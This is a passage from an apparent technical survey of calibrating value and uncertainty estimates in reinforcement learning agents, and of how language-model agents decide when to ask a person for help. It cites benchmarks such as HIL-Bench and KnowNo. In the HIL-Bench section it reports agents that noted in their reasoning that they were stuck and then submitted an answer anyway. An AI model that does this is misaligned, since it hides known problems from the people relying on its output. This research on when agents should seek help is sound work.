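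They first tried recalibration on contextual bandits, with an agent that takes the action with the highest value of $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, so the size of the uncertainty affects its choice. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, action A has a mean of 1 and a stated standard deviation of 0.1, and action B has a mean of 0.8 and a stated standard deviation of 0.25. The agent takes A, which scores 1.1 to B's 1.05. If both standard deviations should be twice as large, it should take B, which would score 1.3 to A's 1.2. The table gives total rewards over 2,000 examples, averaged over ten trials.

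| Problem | Original | Recalibrated | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (artificial) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (artificial) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration helped on all four real datasets, where the agent's linear model is wrong, although the mushroom results varied a lot between trials. The model is correct for the artificial problems, so recalibration had nothing to correct there. On the real datasets, even the recalibrated agent earned far less than the best possible reward, because correcting its uncertainty estimates doesn't enable a linear model to fit nonlinear rewards.

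In a second test, the agent ordered perishable goods for a supermarket and lost a point for every unit of waste or unmet demand. The uncorrected agent ordered too little. Recalibration cut unmet demand from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent of the units shipped and raised waste from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent. The total penalty fell 18 per cent, from 20,506 to 16,793, although Malik and colleagues give 14 per cent in their text. In a simulation of a running cheetah, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

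Most of this evidence is about reward. Malik and colleagues plot calibration for one bandit dataset and for one dimension of a control task. In both cases the target is a reward or a next state, not an action value. They also point out that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

### Recalibrating the values themselves

van der Laan and Kallus correct the value estimates instead of the uncertainty around them. Their method, *Iterated Bellman Calibration*, doesn't need complete returns. It uses single transitions that played no part in training the network, and for action values it works as follows.

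1. Freeze the network and record its prediction $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each held-out state and action.
2. Sort the predictions into bins.
3. For each transition, add the reward to the discounted corrected value of the next state and action. (On the first pass, this is the network's own value.)
4. Make the average of these targets in each bin the bin's new value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.

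With $n_b$ transitions in bin $b$, and $g_k$ as the correction after $k$ passes, step 4 is

$$g_{k+1}(b) = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b}\left[r_i + \gamma\, g_k\left(\hat Q(s_i',a_i')\right)\right].$$

After its three lucky climbs, the robot predicts 10 for climbing the ramp and 8 for turning left at the junction. Suppose it makes 100 more trips, all by the ramp, and gets stuck on 20 of them. The first pass of updates lowers the value of climbing to 4 but leaves turning left at 8, because the target for turning left is still computed from the old value of 10. The second pass lowers turning left to 2.6. If the prediction for turning right stays at 4.58, the robot now turns right, which is the better route.

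Now suppose the robot makes another 100 trips by the corridor. The last move along the corridor is worth 10, and the network correctly predicts 10, so this move shares a bin with climbing the ramp. The average target in that bin is 7. Working backwards from 7 gives turning left a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 5.3$ and lowers the value of turning right from a correct 4.58 to 2.39. Every bin now matches its average target, but the robot still turns left. The correction can't separate the ramp from the corridor because its only input is the network's prediction, which is 10 for both.

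The bound on value error described earlier has one term for calibration error and one for information missing from the prediction, and recalibration can reduce only the first. van der Laan and Kallus also work out what happens with limited data. After $K$ passes with $B$ bins and $n$ transitions, and leaving out some smaller terms, the error in the corrected state values $V_K$ is at most

$$\gamma^K \|\hat v - V_B\|_\infty + \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left\{\min_h \|h - v_0\| + c\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}\log\frac{n}{B}}\right\}.$$

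$V_B$ is the result of infinitely many passes, $v_0$ is the true value function, $h$ ranges over all ways of assigning one value to each bin, and $c$ is a constant. The first term shrinks quickly; with $\gamma = 0.9$, its factor is 0.005 after 50 passes. The middle term comes from the missing information, and the last comes from sampling noise. More bins preserve more of the original prediction but leave fewer transitions in each. A reasonable compromise is about $n^{1/3}$ bins, or 20 for 8,000 transitions.

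The correction worked well in simulations where the original values had the wrong scale but were still informative. For example, van der Laan and Kallus trained a value model on 2,000 samples, changed the rewards to $2 + 1.5r$, and fitted the correction to 100 new samples. The mean squared error of the values fell to 63 per cent of its former level. When they stopped training after four Bellman updates, the error fell to 78 per cent.

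The test evaluated 11 policies on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using recordings from a standard benchmark. In each of 20 random splits, 60 per cent of the trajectories were used to train the network, 20 per cent to fit the correction and 20 per cent to test it. The table shows each error divided by the uncorrected network's error. The "hybrid" version chooses its bins with one isotonic regression and then keeps them fixed.

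| Measure | Hybrid bins | Ordinary bins |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman calibration error, simple estimate | 0.787 | 0.874 |
| Bellman calibration error, bias-corrected estimate | 0.771 | 0.860 |
| Squared error against the Bellman targets | 1.002 | 1.064 |

The correction made the values more consistent with their targets on average but didn't make them fit individual targets any better. The error in the policies' overall returns was nearly unchanged, at 0.978. A straight-line correction and a purely isotonic one didn't help and could make calibration worse. All four versions gave large gains on a deliberately undertrained network. The method therefore seems most useful for a network with an obvious error of scale, and it doesn't estimate the remaining uncertainty.

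### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any network's predictions into intervals with a guaranteed rate of coverage. One takes $N$ held-out returns, computes the absolute error of each prediction, and sorts the errors. The interval for a new return is the prediction plus or minus $q$, where $q$ is the $k$-th smallest error and

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The interval contains the new return with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the network is. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, explain that this guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all the errors. With 99 trips and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90, and the new error has a 90 per cent chance of being among the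 90 smallest of 100. After only three trips, $k$ is 4. There is no fourth error, so the interval is infinite, which is appropriate because three lucky climbs are weak evidence.

The guarantee holds on average over states, so the intervals can be too narrow beside the stairwell if they are too wide elsewhere. It also applies to individual returns, so the robot can't use an interval's width to judge when it has learned enough to stop calling for help.

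Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, extend the method to tasks that never end, where nobody observes a complete return. They add up $k$ real rewards and fill in the rest with a draw from a learned distribution of returns $\hat\eta$. If the network is wrong about the rest, coverage can fall below $1-\alpha$ by up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left|\hat w - w\right| + \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bar W_1(\eta,\hat\eta)\right]}.$$

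The weights $w$ correct for differences between the calibration states and the test states, $L$ limits how concentrated the returns can be, and $\bar W_1$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the true and learned distributions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.8$, using five real rewards instead of one cuts the second term by 36 per cent but widens the intervals.

Gan and colleagues measured coverage in two small simulated problems. Their 90 per cent intervals contained close to 90 per cent of returns, while intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained too few. They report similar results for Mountain Car.

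### When the policy changes the data

A learning agent breaks exchangeability whenever it changes its policy. Suppose the robot calibrates its intervals on 99 trips along the corridor, each returning exactly 4.58. Every error is zero, so the intervals have no width. If the robot then switches to the ramp and correctly predicts an average return of 2.6, its "90 per cent" intervals will never contain a return.

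Several partial remedies exist. Barber and colleagues give recent data more weight, which reduces the loss of coverage when conditions drift. Gan and colleagues weight old trips by how likely the new policy is to produce them, relative to the old one. If the old policy turned left on 10 per cent of trips and the new one does so on 90 per cent, each old left turn counts nine times as much. No weighting can help if the old policy never turned left, so their theorem requires the old policy to take each action at least some of the time.

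*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car driving among pedestrians who react to it. The car needs a wide safety margin if pedestrians are unpredictable, but changing the margin changes how the car drives and therefore how they behave. In each episode, the method computes a conformal margin from data collected under the current policy. Before the next policy takes over, it adds an allowance proportional to the change in the controls. This preserves the safety guarantee if the initial margin is safe and there is a known limit on how strongly pedestrians can react. The method suits policies that change gradually. A Q-learning agent can switch from the corridor to the ramp after a tiny change in its values, so it could need a very large allowance.

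Other methods adjust their thresholds as they run. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such method, AdaptNC, guarantees only the long-run average. So an agent could meet a 90 per cent standard over 1,000 steps and still miss on all 100 steps near a stairwell. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) shows that weighted conformal methods can in principle handle data an agent collects itself, but practical versions still need assumptions to keep the calculation manageable.

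### Two conformal methods in value learning

Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, built calibration into the training of a deep Q-network. Their agent, CEQR-DQN, learns quantiles of the return and a separate evidential estimate of its uncertainty. An extra loss term raises a quantile when too few training targets fall below it, lowers it when too many do, and favours narrow intervals. The evidential intervals are meant to contain 90 per cent of the bootstrapped targets.

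They compared it with an earlier uncertainty-aware agent on five simplified Atari games, with 25 random seeds. Its best episode scored between 66 and 110 per cent higher in four games and slightly lower in the fifth. However, they do not report the intervals' coverage in the games, and they say that the guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning. They checked the intervals only on an artificial regression problem, where unfamiliar inputs kept coverage below 90 per cent, although epistemic uncertainty rose sharply on those inputs. Even full coverage of the training targets would not show that the intervals contain the true values, because the targets include the network's own errors.

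Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses a conformal quantile to decide how cautious an offline agent should be in each state. The agent holds out a fifth of its dataset and computes the gap between each value and its bootstrapped target. It then divides the ensemble's disagreement $\sigma(s)$ by the 90 per cent quantile of these gaps:

$$u(s) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}$$

Training uses a more pessimistic estimate of a state's value where $u(s)$ is high. UNIQ averaged 85.2 across nine simulated movement tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 92.9 for a much larger ensemble.

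Upadhyay also reports only scores, and describes $\hat q$ as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. UNIQ divides disagreement, which measures ignorance, by $\hat q$, which also includes randomness. At the foot of the ramp, even a perfect estimate of 4 is off by 6 when the robot reaches the bay and by 24 when it gets stuck, so $\hat q$ is 24 if the held-out data are all climbs. A disagreement of 5, which is about right after three trips, then gives $u = 0.21$, and UNIQ treats the state as well explored.

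The evidence for the conformal step is also weaker than it first appears. On one Hopper task, UNIQ scored 59.3 with the step and 16.1 without it, but the two versions also differed in how pessimistic they were set to be. With that setting equal, the conformal version scored 13.7. Averaged over four tasks, with one random seed, the conformal version scored slightly higher, 48.0 to 45.2.

### Why rescaling can't repair a ranking

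UNIQ divides every state's disagreement by the same number, so the ranking of states by uncertainty stays the same. Any strictly increasing function $f$ also preserves the ranking, since $u_1 < u_2$ implies $f(u_1) < f(u_2)$. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that such a correction changes where one should set a threshold but does not change the area under the ROC curve. In the earlier example, it could turn agent C, which understated its risks tenfold, into agent B, but it could not improve agent A, which gave every state the same risk.

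The robot's uncertainty was 1 in the corridors, where its typical error was 1, and 0.5 by the stairwell, where its typical error was 5. Correcting this requires a decreasing function that maps 0.5 to 5 and 1 to 1. Isotonic regression fits only non-decreasing functions, so at best it gives both places the same uncertainty. Grouping the uncertainties into bins and correcting each bin separately could reverse the order, but only if the calibration data include the stairwell, and the correction would then apply to every other state with an uncertainty of 0.5.

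Tests on deployed models show the same limit. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) recalibrated models that detect defects in code. Calibration error often fell below 10 per cent, and sometimes below 1 per cent, but the models usually became only marginally better at choosing which cases to leave to someone else. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) concludes that closing this gap requires ranking the cases differently. To do this, an agent needs a better uncertainty estimate, such as an ensemble with prior functions, or a correction that uses more information about the state.

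The same argument applies to the values. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that an increasing correction never changes which option scores highest, apart from ties. Such a correction to the robot's values of 8 and 4.58 could never make it prefer the corridor. The correction with bins made the robot prefer the corridor after the 100 ramp trips because it could reverse the order of the two values.

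Rescaling can still change which states an agent asks about if its request rule combines uncertainty with the gap between actions. Suppose an agent's estimated standard deviations are all half the correct size. In one state, two actions look equally good, and the estimated standard deviation of the difference in their values is 0.05. In another, one action looks better by 1, and the estimated standard deviation is 0.5. The expected losses from acting alone appear to be 0.020 and 0.004, so a request seems more worthwhile in the first state. Doubling the standard deviations to correct them raises the expected losses to 0.040 and 0.083, which makes a request more worthwhile in the second state.

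### Held-out data and unvisited states

All these corrections use errors measured in some states to correct estimates in others. The table shows what data each method needs and what the method does in a state the agent has never visited.

| Method | Data for the correction | In an unvisited state |
|---|---|---|
| Regression recalibration | Predictions with matching outcomes, preferably held out | Applies the same correction as everywhere else |
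| Recalibrated environment model | A share of the transitions from every round | The same, until the agent goes there and refits |
| Iterated Bellman Calibration | Transitions not used to train the network | Uses the average for visited states with similar predictions |
| Conformal intervals for returns | Held-out returns, or partial returns completed by a model | Uses errors from elsewhere, without a guarantee |
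| CEQR-DQN | Training batches, with no separate set | Relies on the evidential estimate to rise |
| UNIQ | A fifth of the recorded dataset | Divides the raw disagreement by the same constant |

Held-out data from the same trips don't solve this problem, because they come from the same places as the training data. The robot that has only wandered along level corridors has no stairs in its held-out trips either. At the top of the stairwell, its ensemble members all predict 0, so its estimated uncertainty there is zero. If its uncertainty on the held-out trips is too small by a factor of two, the robot will double its uncertainty estimates everywhere, but the estimate at the stairwell will remain zero.

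## Confidence and requests for help in language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads the task and the results so far and writes the next action, such as a search, a file edit or a question to the user. These agents rarely learn action values by Q-learning, but many state how likely they are to succeed, and a tester can treat that probability as a value estimate.

### Success probability as a value

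As noted earlier, an action value is a probability of success if success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting. With $Y$ as the outcome,

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Y \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right] = P_\pi\left(Y = 1 \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right).$$

An agent that states a confidence of 0.8 is predicting an average return of 0.8, which a tester can check against the share of attempts that succeed.

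Because no reward arrives before the end, the Bellman equation requires the current probability of success to equal the average of the probabilities one step later. Shaikh (2026) proves this for a Bayesian belief about success in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. For example, an agent at 0.6 is about to run a test that it has an even chance of passing. If a pass would raise its belief to 0.9, a failure must lower it to 0.3. An agent whose confidence rises on average as it works must be miscalibrated at some point, because its actual success rate over those runs is fixed and can't match both its earlier and later average confidence.

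Usually, a language-model agent writes its confidence as text, or a program reads it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token (a word or part of a word). Neither method involves a bootstrapped target of the kind used to train Q-values.

Process reward models, which score partial solutions, are closer to learned value functions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) interprets the score as the probability that a given language model will reach a correct answer if it continues from that point. By this measure, the scores from leading process reward models are often too high. This probability depends on which model continues, so a score that is accurate for a strong model can be too high for a weak one.

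*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares such scores with the success rates of repeated continuations. One of its measures is a Brier score that counts only overestimates. If half the continuations succeed, a score of 0.8 adds 0.09 to the error and a score of 0.2 adds nothing. With a true success rate of 0.5 and 16 continuations, sampling noise would make a correct score of 0.5 look too high about 40 per cent of the time.

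Calibration can differ between easy and hard problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge model's probability that an answer is right as a training reward. The judge was slightly underconfident over the full training set but overconfident on hard problems, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 when 17 per cent of the answers were right. The paper proposes recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, since a correction fitted to the full set would raise the probabilities and make the overconfidence worse.

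### Confidence during a task

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five language models report their confidence at every step of simulated shopping (WebShop), household (ALFWorld) and website (REAL) tasks. The models were overconfident throughout. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the task and the prompt. With the plainest prompt, it succeeded on 32 per cent of WebShop tasks and had a calibration error of 0.48. The model's average final confidence must have been about 80 per cent, because every group of runs was overconfident.

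The same confidences still helped to rank runs on WebShop and ALFWorld, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 and 0.85. On REAL it was only 0.42, which is worse than guessing. These figures use the confidence at the last step, when it is too late to ask for help, so they don't show that the agent could have picked the right moment to ask.

Combining the confidences from all the steps of a run can give a misleadingly good ranking. On ALFWorld, multiplying them gave an area under the curve of 0.91, but Matsnev got 0.92 after replacing every confidence with a random number. The product mostly reflected the number of steps, and failed runs were longer.

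An agent's low confidence may mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and asking the user helps mainly when the request is unclear. Matsnev therefore had the agents report a separate *request uncertainty*, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one with critical details missing, and prompted them to ask the user whenever this value reached a threshold. To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks. The table gives the share of unclear ALFWorld requests on which each model asked the user for help.

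| Model | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64% | 61% | 30% |

One threshold doesn't suit every model. Raising the threshold doesn't guarantee fewer requests, because it is part of the prompt and can change the numbers the model writes. At a threshold of 0.5, the separate signal raised the average F1 score for asking on ALFWorld by 73 per cent compared with a single confidence score. On WebShop, GPT-5.1 still asked for help with only about one in ten unclear requests. The extra instructions also lowered average success across all models and tasks from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent.

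### Finding out that information is missing

Matsnev's unclear requests had details missing from the start, but in practice an agent may discover a gap only after it has begun. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks of this kind, half on software and half on SQL database queries. Each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions. The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The tasks were almost impossible without those answers.

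Across both kinds of task, models solved 75 to 89 per cent with full information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, may ask | SQL gaps found | Software, full information | Software, may ask | Software gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
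| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap. If Claude found each of four gaps with an independent probability of 0.61, it would find all four in 14 per cent of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36 per cent of tasks. That is close to its actual result on SQL.

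These results describe models from early 2026, and newer ones do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. The ranking's scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the original paper, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 in the ranking and 24 in the paper, but the improvement is much larger than that difference.

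Trinh and colleagues' analysis of more than 3,600 failures suggests two causes of missed requests for help. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting the problem. Claude often detected a problem but continued. In 45 per cent of its failures to follow the task's requirements, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Better calibration might help with undetected problems, but an agent that already reports high uncertainty needs a rule that makes it ask for help when uncertainty is high.

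Training can improve both steps. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 0.3 for a question that addressed a gap and −0.1 for a useless one. With these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of addressing a gap. The model also received a final reward for the share of gaps it found, which lowers that threshold to about 15 per cent in a task with four gaps. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. However, every task contained gaps, so the test doesn't show how often the trained model would interrupt someone whose request was complete.

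### A threshold for handing over a task

Shaikh derives a request threshold for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through an answer. Let $b$ be the probability that the small model's answer will be right, $q$ the larger model's success rate, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, and $\kappa$ the cost of each of the $T-t$ remaining steps. Handing over is better than finishing alone when

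$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, the threshold at the last step is 0.75. If the small model's stated belief is 0.8 but its true chance of success is 0.5, it keeps the task and loses 0.5 on average, whereas handing over would lose 0.25. Shaikh proves that the average excess loss from this rule is at most $L\,\mathbb{E}|\hat b - b|$, where $\hat b$ is the stated belief.

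In a simulation, Shaikh made some failing cases look exactly like successful ones. As these cases rose from zero to 30 per cent of all failures, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, yet the system asked for help less often, handing over 37 per cent of tasks instead of 47 per cent.

Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than the decision rule. The bound doesn't establish this, because it only limits the loss from bad beliefs, and another result from the same simulation counts against it. With correct beliefs, an agent using the threshold above handed over 68 per cent of tasks and reached 93.4 per cent accuracy. An agent using a rule that also allowed for the benefit of waiting for more evidence handed over 40 per cent, reached 96.0 per cent accuracy and used less computation.

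Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The small model solved 62 per cent alone. Handing over to the larger model whenever the small model's belief fell below 0.5 raised this to 75 per cent, with about the same total number of generated tokens. Each token from the larger model takes more computation, so the token count understates the total computation used. The larger model solved only 54 of the small model's 97 failures, so handing over the other 43 would not have helped, however uncertain the small model was.

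### Requests that are sure to lose points

Models can also ask when they shouldn't. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source. With confidence $z$, expert accuracy $a_H$, a fixed fee $c_0$ and a waiting cost $w$, a model should consult the expert when

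$$z < a_H - c_0 - w.$$

With a waiting penalty of 1.5, even a correct expert answer scores at most −0.5, while a wrong answer without help scores 0. The models still asked for help in 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of trials. Miscalibration can't explain this result, because no level of confidence justifies a request at that penalty. In a wider check of 46 models, 16 clearly asked more than half the time under the same penalty.

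All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was lower, but the quality of the help barely affected how often they asked. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent, with no costs, should have increased the request rate by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

You et al. then applied the formula outside the model. On a different set of questions, with another language model as the expert, eight models scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question this way than when they made their own decisions. A rule based only on each model's overall accuracy did just as well. The gain therefore came from comparing the expected scores correctly, and the models' confidence in their answers to individual questions added nothing.

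### KnowNo and its successors

An earlier method, KnowNo, also leaves the decision to a separate rule. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed it for robots that use a language model to plan. It applies conformal prediction to a list of options:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
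2. The model chooses among the five letters, and its token probabilities serve as confidences.
3. On held-out scenarios, the program subtracts the probability of the correct option from 1 and finds a high quantile $\hat q$ of the results.
4. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.
5. The robot acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks a person.

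Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, and $\hat q$ is 0.7. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, both remain as options, so the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.8, only that bowl remains, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

With a target of 85 per cent, the robot should complete at least 85 per cent of new tasks if they come from the same distribution as the held-out tasks and the person always answers correctly. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gives to a correct option at any step. KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods they compared it with.

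The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. If the model often gives the correct option a probability of only 0.05, $\hat q$ rises to about 0.95, more options remain, and the robot asks more often. Overconfidence therefore leads mainly to extra requests in familiar conditions, but in unfamiliar ones the robot can still be left with a single wrong option and act on it.

KnowNo also asks whenever several options remain, whether or not an answer would improve the outcome. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, address this by defining a missed-support error. Let $g = 1$ if help would have improved the agent's output, and let $a = 0$ if the agent acts alone. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping

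$$P(a = 0 \mid g = 1) \le \varepsilon.$$

In one formulation of the problem, the best policy provably asks for help when the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold. An agent learns whether help is useful only by asking, so an algorithm for this setting also asks at random in a small share of the cases below the threshold. It uses the answers to adjust the threshold and improve its estimate of when help is useful.

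Kiyani and colleagues compared methods for deciding when a language model should ask for help, using three models on diagnosis, database, household planning and mathematics tasks. They set each method to miss needed help as often as the model did when it decided for itself, then compared how often each method asked. Using scores learned from a representation of the input led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using raw confidence sometimes led to fewer requests and sometimes to far more.

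The guarantee holds without assumptions about the data, but it is loose. If the agent requests help at random in 10 per cent of the cases below the threshold, and help would have been useful in 1,000 cases, the sampling term alone adds 0.59 to the allowed error rate at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing that term to 0.05 takes about 140,000 such cases. In the experiments, the error settled near its target much sooner.

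### What carries over to action values

The missed-support error applies directly to Q-learning agents. Measuring it in a simulator would give the count of missed requests that Nuttall's experiments lacked.

Random requests could also help an agent whose stated uncertainty is wrongly zero. Under a threshold rule, the hospital robot never calls the operator after its three lucky climbs. If it also called at random on 5 per cent of its visits to the junction, the operator's first answer would reveal the mistake. Random requests wouldn't be safe enough at the top of the stairwell, where the robot may get only one chance.

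Calibration figures for a language model's written confidence don't apply to Q-networks. Errors in written confidence don't come from maximisation bias or shared bootstrapped targets, so they don't indicate how large those effects are in a Q-network. Rewording the penalty can't make a Q-learning agent with a programmed request rule ask for help more often. An agent that learns the value of asking could still make needless requests if it overestimates that value.

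A success probability $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so a threshold on it doesn't depend on the units of reward, unlike a threshold on the variance of Q-values. It also determines the variance of a single return, which is $p(1-p)$ when the outcome is 0 or 1. But it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that must bet on a fair coin should have a confidence of 0.5, and so should one that must delete one of two folders and can't tell which the user meant, but only the second has a reason to ask.
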